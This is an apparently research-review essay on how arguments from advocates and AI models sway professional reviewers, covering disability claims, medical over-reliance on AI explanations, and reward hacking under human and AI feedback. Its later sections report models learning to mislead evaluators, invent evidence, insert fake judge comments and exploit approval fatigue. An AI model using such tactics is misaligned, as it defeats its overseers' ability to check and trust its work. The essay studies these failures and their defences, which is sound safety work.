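The judge assigned to a claim mattered even more. GAO estimated that a typical claim would succeed 42% of the time before a strict judge (at the 5th percentile) and 88% of the time before a lenient one (at the 95th), a gap of about 2.3 in log-odds. Offices generally assigned cases to judges in rotation, so the gap probably reflects differences between judges rather than between their cases. When judges disagree this much about similar claims, many claims must be close cases for at least some of them, which leaves room for advocacy.

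Claimants who attended their hearings in person were only 2.8 percentage points more likely to win than those who appeared by video, though GAO did not design its analysis to establish cause and effect.

Better evidence on cause and effect comes from an earlier stage, when a state examiner reviews the file without a hearing. *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) covers 7.4 million applications from 2010 to 2014. Judges had begun to reject more appeals, so law firms lost income and some looked for clients among people applying for the first time. Claimants were more likely to have a representative if they lived where these firms handled a larger share of appeals. The researchers used these local differences to estimate the effect of representation on the roughly 10% of claimants for whom having a representative depended on where they lived.

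For these claimants, having a representative raised the chance of an award at the first review by 23 percentage points, from about 15% to 38%. It also made them 45 points less likely to appeal and shortened the whole process by 316 days. But it did not detectably change the share who eventually won benefits. Representatives apparently helped people who would have won on appeal to win at the first review instead.

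A simple comparison of claimants with and without representatives would have missed nearly all of the benefit. It shows a gain of less than one percentage point at the first review, because representatives took many claims that examiners tend to reject, such as those for back pain. People with the clearest cases, including the terminally ill, were less likely to have a representative. Selection therefore hid the benefit at this stage, but may have exaggerated it in the hearings GAO studied.

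The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hoynes and colleagues used the market shares of large, medium and small law firms as three separate sources of variation, and got conflicting estimates of the effect on first awards. They think representation may help some groups of claimants more than others. The method also assumes that the local presence of law firms affected claims only through representation. Several checks support that assumption but cannot prove it.

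### How a codified standard limits advocates

Social Security has an unusually detailed standard for disability. It publishes a long list of medical conditions that qualify a person automatically if the evidence meets the criteria. People who don't meet the criteria can still qualify if the examiner judges that they couldn't work, given their age, education and experience.

Hoynes and colleagues found that representatives mattered less when the examiner had to use judgment. About 20 of the 23 points came from people who qualified under the list, and the remaining gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Representatives helped people with mental impairments, largely by showing that their conditions met the criteria, but did little for people with back pain, which rarely meets them.

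Advocates were therefore still useful under a detailed standard if they knew the rules and could match the evidence to them. But such a standard can limit their power to win cases that fail to meet it. The unchanged share of eventual awards suggests that representatives were not winning large numbers of undeserved benefits, although the study had no independent measure of who was unable to work.

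The review also took place on paper, which gave representatives little chance to charm or pressure the examiner. A judge who meets the claimant and hears the representative might respond differently, even under the same rules. A checklist protects the decision only if someone checks the evidence behind each item. An advocate with a convincing but false medical record would find it easier to satisfy a checklist than to persuade a sceptical examiner.

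### Drug panels and public comments

Drug approval has a demanding standard of evidence, but it can also involve live presentations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice on a drug, and the committee hears both the company and the agency's own reviewers interpret the trial results. Researchers cannot tell from the votes alone how much the presentation matters, because a company with better results also has an easier case to present. To separate the two, they would have to show the same data to comparable committees with different presenters.

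Agencies also receive written arguments when they make general rules. In the United States, an agency usually publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and responds to the main points in the final version. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 rules and nearly 1,700 comments, and found that final rules moved towards what business commenters wanted but not towards what others wanted. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

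The study shows which groups had influence, but not how much of it came from skilled argument. Businesses may write better comments, but they can also pay for data and specialist lawyers, and they may have spoken to officials before the draft rule appeared. Agencies may also have good reason to listen to the companies that will have to follow it.

Companies can also make their arguments look more widely shared than they are. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) traced donations from companies to nonprofits. Soon after receiving a donation, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the donor, and its comments resembled the donor's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to a company's comment when the company's recent grantees had also commented.

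That last result does not prove that the grantees influenced the agency, since companies may mobilise their allies on rules where they already expect to succeed. But an official who doesn't know about the donations could easily mistake one interest for several independent sources that agree, which would give the company more influence without improving its argument.

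## How far AI arguments move professionals

AI models can now do much of the writing that lawyers, grant applicants and patent attorneys do. How far this writing sways a professional depends on how well the models argue and how much the professional's expertise protects against persuasion. Researchers have measured the models' skill mostly on members of the public, and the protective effect of expertise mostly on doctors.

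### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, offered 888 people money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted online with a partner, who was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the partner had secret instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned money when they succeeded.

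People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. When Claude argued for the right answer, they got 82%, and when it argued for the wrong one, 55%. With human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%. Claude's honest arguments raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.69 and its dishonest ones lowered them by 0.65, so it could push people towards a wrong answer about as strongly as towards the right one.

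Some of this effect comes from the answer rather than the argument, since someone who is unsure may go along with whatever answer a partner names. The experiment can't separate the two because no group got an answer without reasons. The gap between Claude and the human persuaders is a better measure of skill, since both named an answer. Quiz takers went along with Claude's wrong answers 46% of the time and with a person's 35% of the time. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 85%.

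Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on, from about 13 points at the start by about a point with each question, almost entirely because people grew more resistant to its wrong answers. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60% of the time, down from 73%. Quiz takers did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than people at deception but not clearly more persuasive overall, though Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the human persuaders from the first experiment.

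People soon notice that an AI partner is unreliable if it is wrong half the time, but someone who reviews proposals from a model that is usually right will have far fewer chances to learn when to distrust it.

### Champion debaters

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers, who wrote about 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited more skilled persuaders, 56 elite debaters including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the policy issues, paid them to prepare for about eight hours and offered the best performers prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a debater or an AI model.

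Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their messages contained more facts afterwards, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

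The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points. A lawyer with a month to write a brief is not limited to 54 words at a time, so the experiment does not show that AI would write a more persuasive brief, though it would certainly write one faster and more cheaply.

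The AI could change behaviour as well as opinions. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

### Capability and training

If persuasiveness rises with general capability, every new model will be more persuasive, even if its developer doesn't want that. If it comes mainly from training, developers have more control over it.

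*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model increased opinion change by about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The company's later training must therefore have caused the difference.

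The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind, then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one it rated highest. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. The method raised a small model that can run on a laptop from roughly 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Having a model imitate successful conversations made no clear difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

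A newer experiment suggests the opposite about imitation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that training a small model on persuasive texts increased attitude change by 0.30 SDs, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. But they had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, and they measured the gain against that version, which may have written poorly. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which suggests that it was hard for any model to persuade people in this experiment, where they read a text instead of having a conversation.

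Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models have become substantially more persuasive, mainly because of general progress in AI capability. In their first experiment, conversations with four recent models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. An earlier study had found Claude 3.5 no more persuasive than such videos.

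The comparison with adverts is uneven, because the chatbot could answer objections over seven turns, while the videos lasted a minute or less. More capable models weren't reliably more persuasive. xAI's Grok 4 scored well on academic tests when it came out but was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. Claude models came first, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that they also did so against the debaters. Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. Telling GPT-5 to rely on facts and evidence cut its effect from 20 points to 11, a bigger drop than the gap between the best and worst models, though the same instruction made Claude more persuasive.

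Greater capability probably makes models more persuasive, but among the leading models, training and instructions have made at least as much difference. Developers can't rely on these to control how persuasive a model is, because training that rewards human approval may unintentionally teach it to persuade.

### Fluent explanations in dermatology

A doctor who reads an AI model's diagnosis is closer to an adjudicator than the people in the political experiments were, because opinions about immigration have no right answer and those people had no professional standard to apply. The danger is over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgment or the evidence would have been a better guide.

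A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested nearly 800 people, from lay users to primary care physicians, on diagnosing skin disease. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes four kinds of AI help. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the important parts of the picture, or a plain-language explanation from an LLM.

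Lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department. Both results were from the group given written explanations, which was the most accurate group in the first case and the least accurate in the second. The figures seem to compare lay people who had AI help with those who had none, so they combine the effects of the recommendation and the explanation. The explanation had some effect of its own, because the group that got one deferred to the AI most. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

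If both figures are in the same units, the help improves decisions overall as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 divided by 34). The AI exceeded that threshold in this study, and lay people's overall accuracy improved because they deferred to a good model. However, they also found it harder to catch errors they would have caught on their own.

Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation. They did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and written explanations helped them least.

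Lay people and physicians are hard to compare because their tasks differed. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed the diseases that might explain an image. Someone answering a yes-or-no question can simply adopt the AI's answer, whereas a list can include both the AI's answer and one's own. Medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they deferred to wrong advice noticeably more. This difference is better evidence that clinical experience protects people from wrong advice, although students may also trust AI more for other reasons, such as their age.

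### How much weight an explanation carries

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the effect of an AI's explanation separately from that of its recommendation. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each, with five drugs to choose from. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, and the students alone were right 62% of the time. All the students got recommendations, but only half got reasons for them, so the difference between the two groups isolates the effect of the argument.

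When the AI was right, explanations raised the probability that students assigned to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because the AI was usually right, explanations improved accuracy by about 3 points overall.

Khanna and colleagues describe the pull of an explanation with a persuasiveness weight:

weight = exp(λ × q)

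Here q is how good the explanation seems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily good explanations sway the student. The student multiplies the odds of the recommended drug by this weight. If λ is zero, the weight is 1 and the explanation doesn't change the odds.

A student who has no idea which of the five drugs is right should give the AI's choice a 73% chance, or odds of 2.7 to 1, because the AI is right 73% of the time. A weight of 1.4 raises those odds to 3.8 to 1, which is a 79% chance. On average, students who got wrong advice with an explanation updated this way, as if the AI were 79% accurate.

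The explanation accounted for only about half of that excess trust. Students who got a wrong recommendation without reasons already treated it as 76% accurate, and adding reasons raised this to 79%. That rise corresponds to a weight of about 1.2, or 0.20 in log-odds, which is close to the effect of a defence lawyer one SD better in Las Vegas. For right advice, the same calculation gives 0.36. These are rough conversions from averages, and the paper's statistics are inconsistent about whether the rise for wrong advice could be due to chance.

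In the model, explanations seem equally good whether the AI is right or wrong. This assumption is plausible because an LLM can write fluent reasons for any drug it picks. If it were exactly true, explanations would raise trust in all advice equally, without making students worse at telling good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues think students did get worse at this, because they revised their beliefs more for wrong advice than for right advice, and explanations widened that gap. But students who already favoured the right drug had little left to revise when the AI agreed with them. Implied trust rose at least as much for right advice as for wrong, so the evidence is stronger for a general increase in trust than for a reduced ability to tell good advice from bad.

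There is no sign that showing uncertainty protected students from explanations of wrong advice. Some students saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. In this format, explanations of wrong advice lowered the probability students gave the right drug by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for a single recommendation, though the difference could be due to chance.

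### Trained physicians and radiologists

Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive sound suggestions and the other half to receive suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors did significantly worse.

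The comparison overstates the harm from bad advice because the other group received good advice, and part of the gap comes from the help that group received. The trial also had no group that got the wrong diagnosis without the accompanying text, so it can't show whether the recommendation itself or the argument for it swayed the physicians.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no AI, and by 7 points compared with the brief diagnosis.

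When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists gave the AI's answer about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30% of the time) as with the brief diagnosis (31%). With the ranked list, they gave its top answer 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities, while a chain of reasoning gives them something to check.

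These percentages come from very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it was brief and seven when it ranked the options, and the cases it got wrong were not all the same. Radiologists are also more likely to make some mistakes on their own than others, and one who independently made the same mistake as GPT-4 would count as having followed it.

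The different error rates also explain some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, since GPT-4 gave better advice in that format. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists who saw the reasoning no longer did significantly better. After a statistical adjustment that used all the cases, the reasoning still had an advantage of about 0.5 in log-odds over the brief diagnosis. The experiment therefore conflicts with the dermatology study, where physicians did best without explanations, less than it seems to.

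The table compares the effects of right and wrong advice. The first two rows show the combined effect of the recommendation and the argument for it, and the last two come closer to isolating the effect of the argument.

| People | What the AI added | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers | An answer and an argument | Accuracy +12 points | Accuracy −15 points |
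| Lay people diagnosing moles | A prediction and a written explanation | Accuracy +13% | Accuracy −21% |
| Medical students | An explanation of the same recommendation | Probability on the right drug +6.3 points | Probability on the right drug −4.9 points |
| Radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning instead of a brief diagnosis | Followed the AI 91% of the time instead of 90% (if its explanation was also right) | Followed the AI 30% of the time instead of 31% (if its explanation was also wrong) |

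### Screening innovation proposals

Grant reviewers have no correct answers to check their decisions against, and the experiment closest to grant review suggests that this gives written reasons more influence. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) worked with MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises. They had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 proposals for a global health competition. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

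Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than screeners without it. When the AI also gave reasons, screeners followed it 12 points more often on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgment about quality, but the reasons made little difference on objective criteria, such as whether an application was complete. Disability claims showed the opposite pattern, with representatives achieving little where the examiner had to use judgment, but GPT-4 was offering busy screeners a ready-made judgment.

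The experts were no more resistant than the other screeners. A later version of the paper compared the decisions with in-depth expert ratings of the same proposals. Both groups with AI help chose better than people working alone. Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendation, but the group that saw them chose no better than the group that saw only the recommendation. The ratings are opinions, so they are a weaker test than a known diagnosis.

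### When expertise protects

Expertise seems to protect people when they can check the AI's claim against what they already know. A physician who has seen thousands of rashes can do that, but a global health expert must predict whether an untried idea will work, without comparable knowledge of similar proposals and their outcomes.

The timing of the AI's advice also matters. In the dermatology study, people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own deferred to it more. Physicians did too, most strongly when a written explanation came first. Zewe reports a suggestion that users be required to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy and late ones barely helped. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong.

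Committing to an answer first does not always protect people from wrong AI advice. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study always answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers. Among students who had started with the right drug, those who then saw a wrong recommendation without reasons gave the right drug a 36% chance, while those who also saw reasons gave it 21%. Wrong advice could do almost nothing to reduce the accuracy of students who had started with the wrong drug. When the AI was right, explanations raised the chance these students gave the right drug by 14 percentage points.

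Knowledge also gave little protection to students who were more competent but less certain, who lost 12 points when wrong advice came with an explanation. Careful reviewers who admit doubt are normally an asset, but they are also easier to talk out of a correct judgment.

Experts are sometimes wrong to resist an AI's argument. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 working alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so those who overruled it were often wrong. The trials with medical students, radiologists and AI-trained physicians all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer errors, so doctors have more reason to defer to them and fewer chances to practice noticing when they shouldn't.

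## What happens to a reviewer when a model is trained to win approval

A lawyer who appears before the same judge for years learns which arguments that judge likes. Developers can give a model far more practice by training it on a reviewer's verdicts on tens of thousands of its attempts. The models that swayed quiz takers and doctors had not been trained on those people's responses.

A model is trained to win approval through reinforcement learning. The model repeatedly writes several answers to a task, the reviewer scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. An answer that scores well because the reviewer made a mistake is reinforced just as much as one that scores well because it is right. If the reviewer reliably makes the same mistake, the model can learn to cause it. Learning to score well by exploiting scoring errors instead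 of doing the task well is called reward hacking.

### Which errors training reinforces

A model can learn to exploit an error only if it stumbles on it first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which of an AI judge's errors a model would exploit first:

exposure = how often the model produces a trick × how often the judge accepts it

A trick that appears in one answer in 100 and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure (frequency times success rate) of 0.006. One that appears in one answer in 1,000 and works 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.0009, so the model should learn the first trick sooner. In 12 of 36 training runs on mathematics problems, a small model learned to exploit its judge. It started with the highest-exposure trick in all 12 runs, but it started with the trick the judge accepted most often in only six.

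The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a boost of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only answer the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly. A reviewer is therefore most exposed to tricks on problems the model can't yet solve honestly.

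Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model beforehand, because on its own it produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Without the planted tricks, the model exploited nothing in 300 training steps. The study helps explain which errors a model finds first, but not how often a model finds any in ordinary training.

### The first test on people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training models to win approval makes them better at convincing people without making them better at the task. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings, build an automatic scorer that imitates those ratings, and train the model to score highly.

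In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading it all would have taken about 15 minutes. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

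The table shows what changed after training. The story task had two versions, one with a scorer built from verdicts on similar arguments and the other with one built from general chatbot ratings. The programming scorer approved any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The last column gives the rise in false approvals in log-odds.

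| Task | Share of outputs approved | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised scorer | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 0.99 |
| Story questions, general scorer | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 0.99 |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 0.78 |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. By a rough calculation from the first two columns, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs, so the evaluators had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

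The evaluators spent at least as much time after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task, made more errors. The trained model made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, so the flawed scorers probably caused this, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

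### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the story experiment. The scorers never saw the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The software also cut the stories so short that the model didn't have enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Under those conditions, the model had little to learn except persuasion. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

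When Chandna and colleagues fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they put the faults back, the newer model learned little but still did not hack the scorer. They reran only the version with the general scorer and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates the effect.

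The experiment is still good evidence of how badly people with little time can judge a model that has learned to seem correct without becoming more accurate. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

Other work supports the general mechanism. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted, including unverified claims and empty rhetoric. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a model rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. In games using cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with a stubborn listener, the model's made-up claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

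### A stronger model against a fixed judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) found reward hacking even when the reviewer could see the whole problem. RLAIF replaces human feedback with an AI judge. In this Google DeepMind experiment, the researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. It voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the share of votes in favour became the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. Working alone, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems.

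They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely yes-or-no verdicts match the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong ones. The reviewer in the earlier example, who approved 80 of 100 good proposals and 20 of 100 bad ones, has an MCC of 0.60. It falls to 0.30 if the reviewer gets worse at telling good proposals from bad and approves 65 good and 35 bad, but only to 0.55 if the reviewer merely becomes more lenient and approves 92 good and 40 bad.

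At first, the model's reward and accuracy both rose. Accuracy then peaked at 72.6% and declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge's MCC kept falling. The model had learned to write in an authoritative tone, say that problems were flawed, and insert fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments. The judge never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

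The ability to win the judge's approval also transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward, with no sign of when to stop training.

### Adding a critic

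The researchers then gave the same model a second set of instructions, to act as a critic. After the solver wrote a solution, the critic argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so when one reward rose, the other fell. Training improved the model in both roles.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only result and the best available one. Avoiding a decline matters more than the two extra points, because in most real tasks nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

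Slower learning may explain some of the delay. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A model that learns more slowly would also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver number its steps lowered its peak accuracy.

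The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, write in a blog post on the study that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, the solver gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, so it has nothing to learn from.

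Limits of 50 to 150 words solved this problem, though they may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with a limit, the critic quibbled over wording and used bold type and capitals. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it received no reward for agreeing.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic used spurious objections to get the judge to reject correct solutions increasingly often. The solver's accuracy still kept rising. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree at first and attack in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The model could already solve most of these easier problems before training, and the researchers had limited the length of its reasoning. That may explain part of the difference, since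 the critic had fewer real errors to find.

These experiments show that the kind of mistake a judge makes depends on which model is trained against it. A model that argues alone learns to get wrong answers approved, while an unrestrained critic learns to get right answers rejected. When a person has to approve proposals, wrongly rejecting one is usually safer than wrongly approving one, but a reviewer who rejects most good proposals won't keep the job for long.

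The critic may not need training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) had a model write many answers and kept those a judge liked best, which imitates training without changing the model. On programming questions, this made the judge approve more answers but made the answers less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic undid much of the damage, and also selecting the critic's best arguments made no measurable difference. In DeepMind's early runs, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. Selecting among answers is a gentler test than training, so a fixed critic may be good enough for selection but fail when the solver is trained.

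### From AI judges to people

Developers cannot easily use a human reviewer for this kind of training. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs used 76,800 verdicts. At ten minutes each, the limit in the programming experiment, those would take a full-time reviewer more than six years. Developers therefore train against an automatic stand-in, and what a model learns from it will fool people only if they make the same mistakes.

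In the programming experiment, the scorer's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). By learning to pass simple tests, the model had also learned to pass the tests people wrote.

Tricks that work on AI judges may not work on people, however. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to win a small AI judge's approval, and the tricks it learned also worked on much stronger judges. One of these judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, chose the model's creative writing over that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. But the winning answers did not do what the user had asked, and a person would probably have noticed.

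*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to fool an AI judge also makes it better at fooling experts. The model was trained to write abstracts that the judge would mistake for those of real NIH grants. People who held or were working towards a biomedical PhD then saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to pick out the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, up from 44% for abstracts the model wrote before training. The margin of error on the 55% is nine points either way, so the increase could be due to chance. Five other AI judges, not used in the training, were fooled about 35% of the time, up from at most 4%.

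The experts were judging whether an abstract was real, not whether the research deserved funding. The model had only a title to work from, so it invented any preliminary findings in its abstracts. A real grant reviewer would also see the full application and might check those findings.

The judge in this experiment kept learning, and each new trick worked for a while and then became less effective. A related task used a judge that did not learn. The model was supposed to write medical abstracts, but 125 of its last 128 were about microplastics and oysters, a theme that happened to win the judge's approval. Human reviewers can also learn if they find out which of their approvals were mistakes, but a reviewer who never finds out is closer to the judge that did not learn.

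Reviewers can also confer, which helps if they make different mistakes. But a second programmer who relies on the same simple tests will approve the same faulty program, and a larger grant panel will still favor good prose if its members share that taste. Unusual or randomly chosen checks should protect reviewers better than more of the usual ones, because a model is less likely to have learned to pass them. Tired reviewers will probably fall back on their most predictable habits. Wen and colleagues did not test conferring or fatigue.

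Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed reviewer, however intelligent, will produce a model that exploits the reviewer's flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. They expect AI judges to do most of the scoring, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. If an auditor's verdicts never affect the reward, the model isn't trained to win the auditor's approval. But that protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes the audit, because the auditor's mistakes then affect which model they keep.

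## How software developers approve the work of AI agents

Human approval of AI proposals is most common in software, where the tools also record each decision. A coding agent is an AI model that can read files, write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

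Developers approve an agent's work at three points. The agent may ask for permission, with little explanation, before it runs a command such as deleting a folder. Before a longer task, it may present a plan, which is largely an argument for doing the work a certain way. Finished work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that other developers can review before someone merges it. The pull request contains code that the reviewer can test and a description that the agent may have written.

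### Commands and plans

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. These figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026), which explains why an automated classifier would replace most of the requests. Anthropic therefore had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review.

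A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because most commands are safe. If 3% of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Other behaviour suggests that users find the approval requests tiresome. About 62% had at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving.

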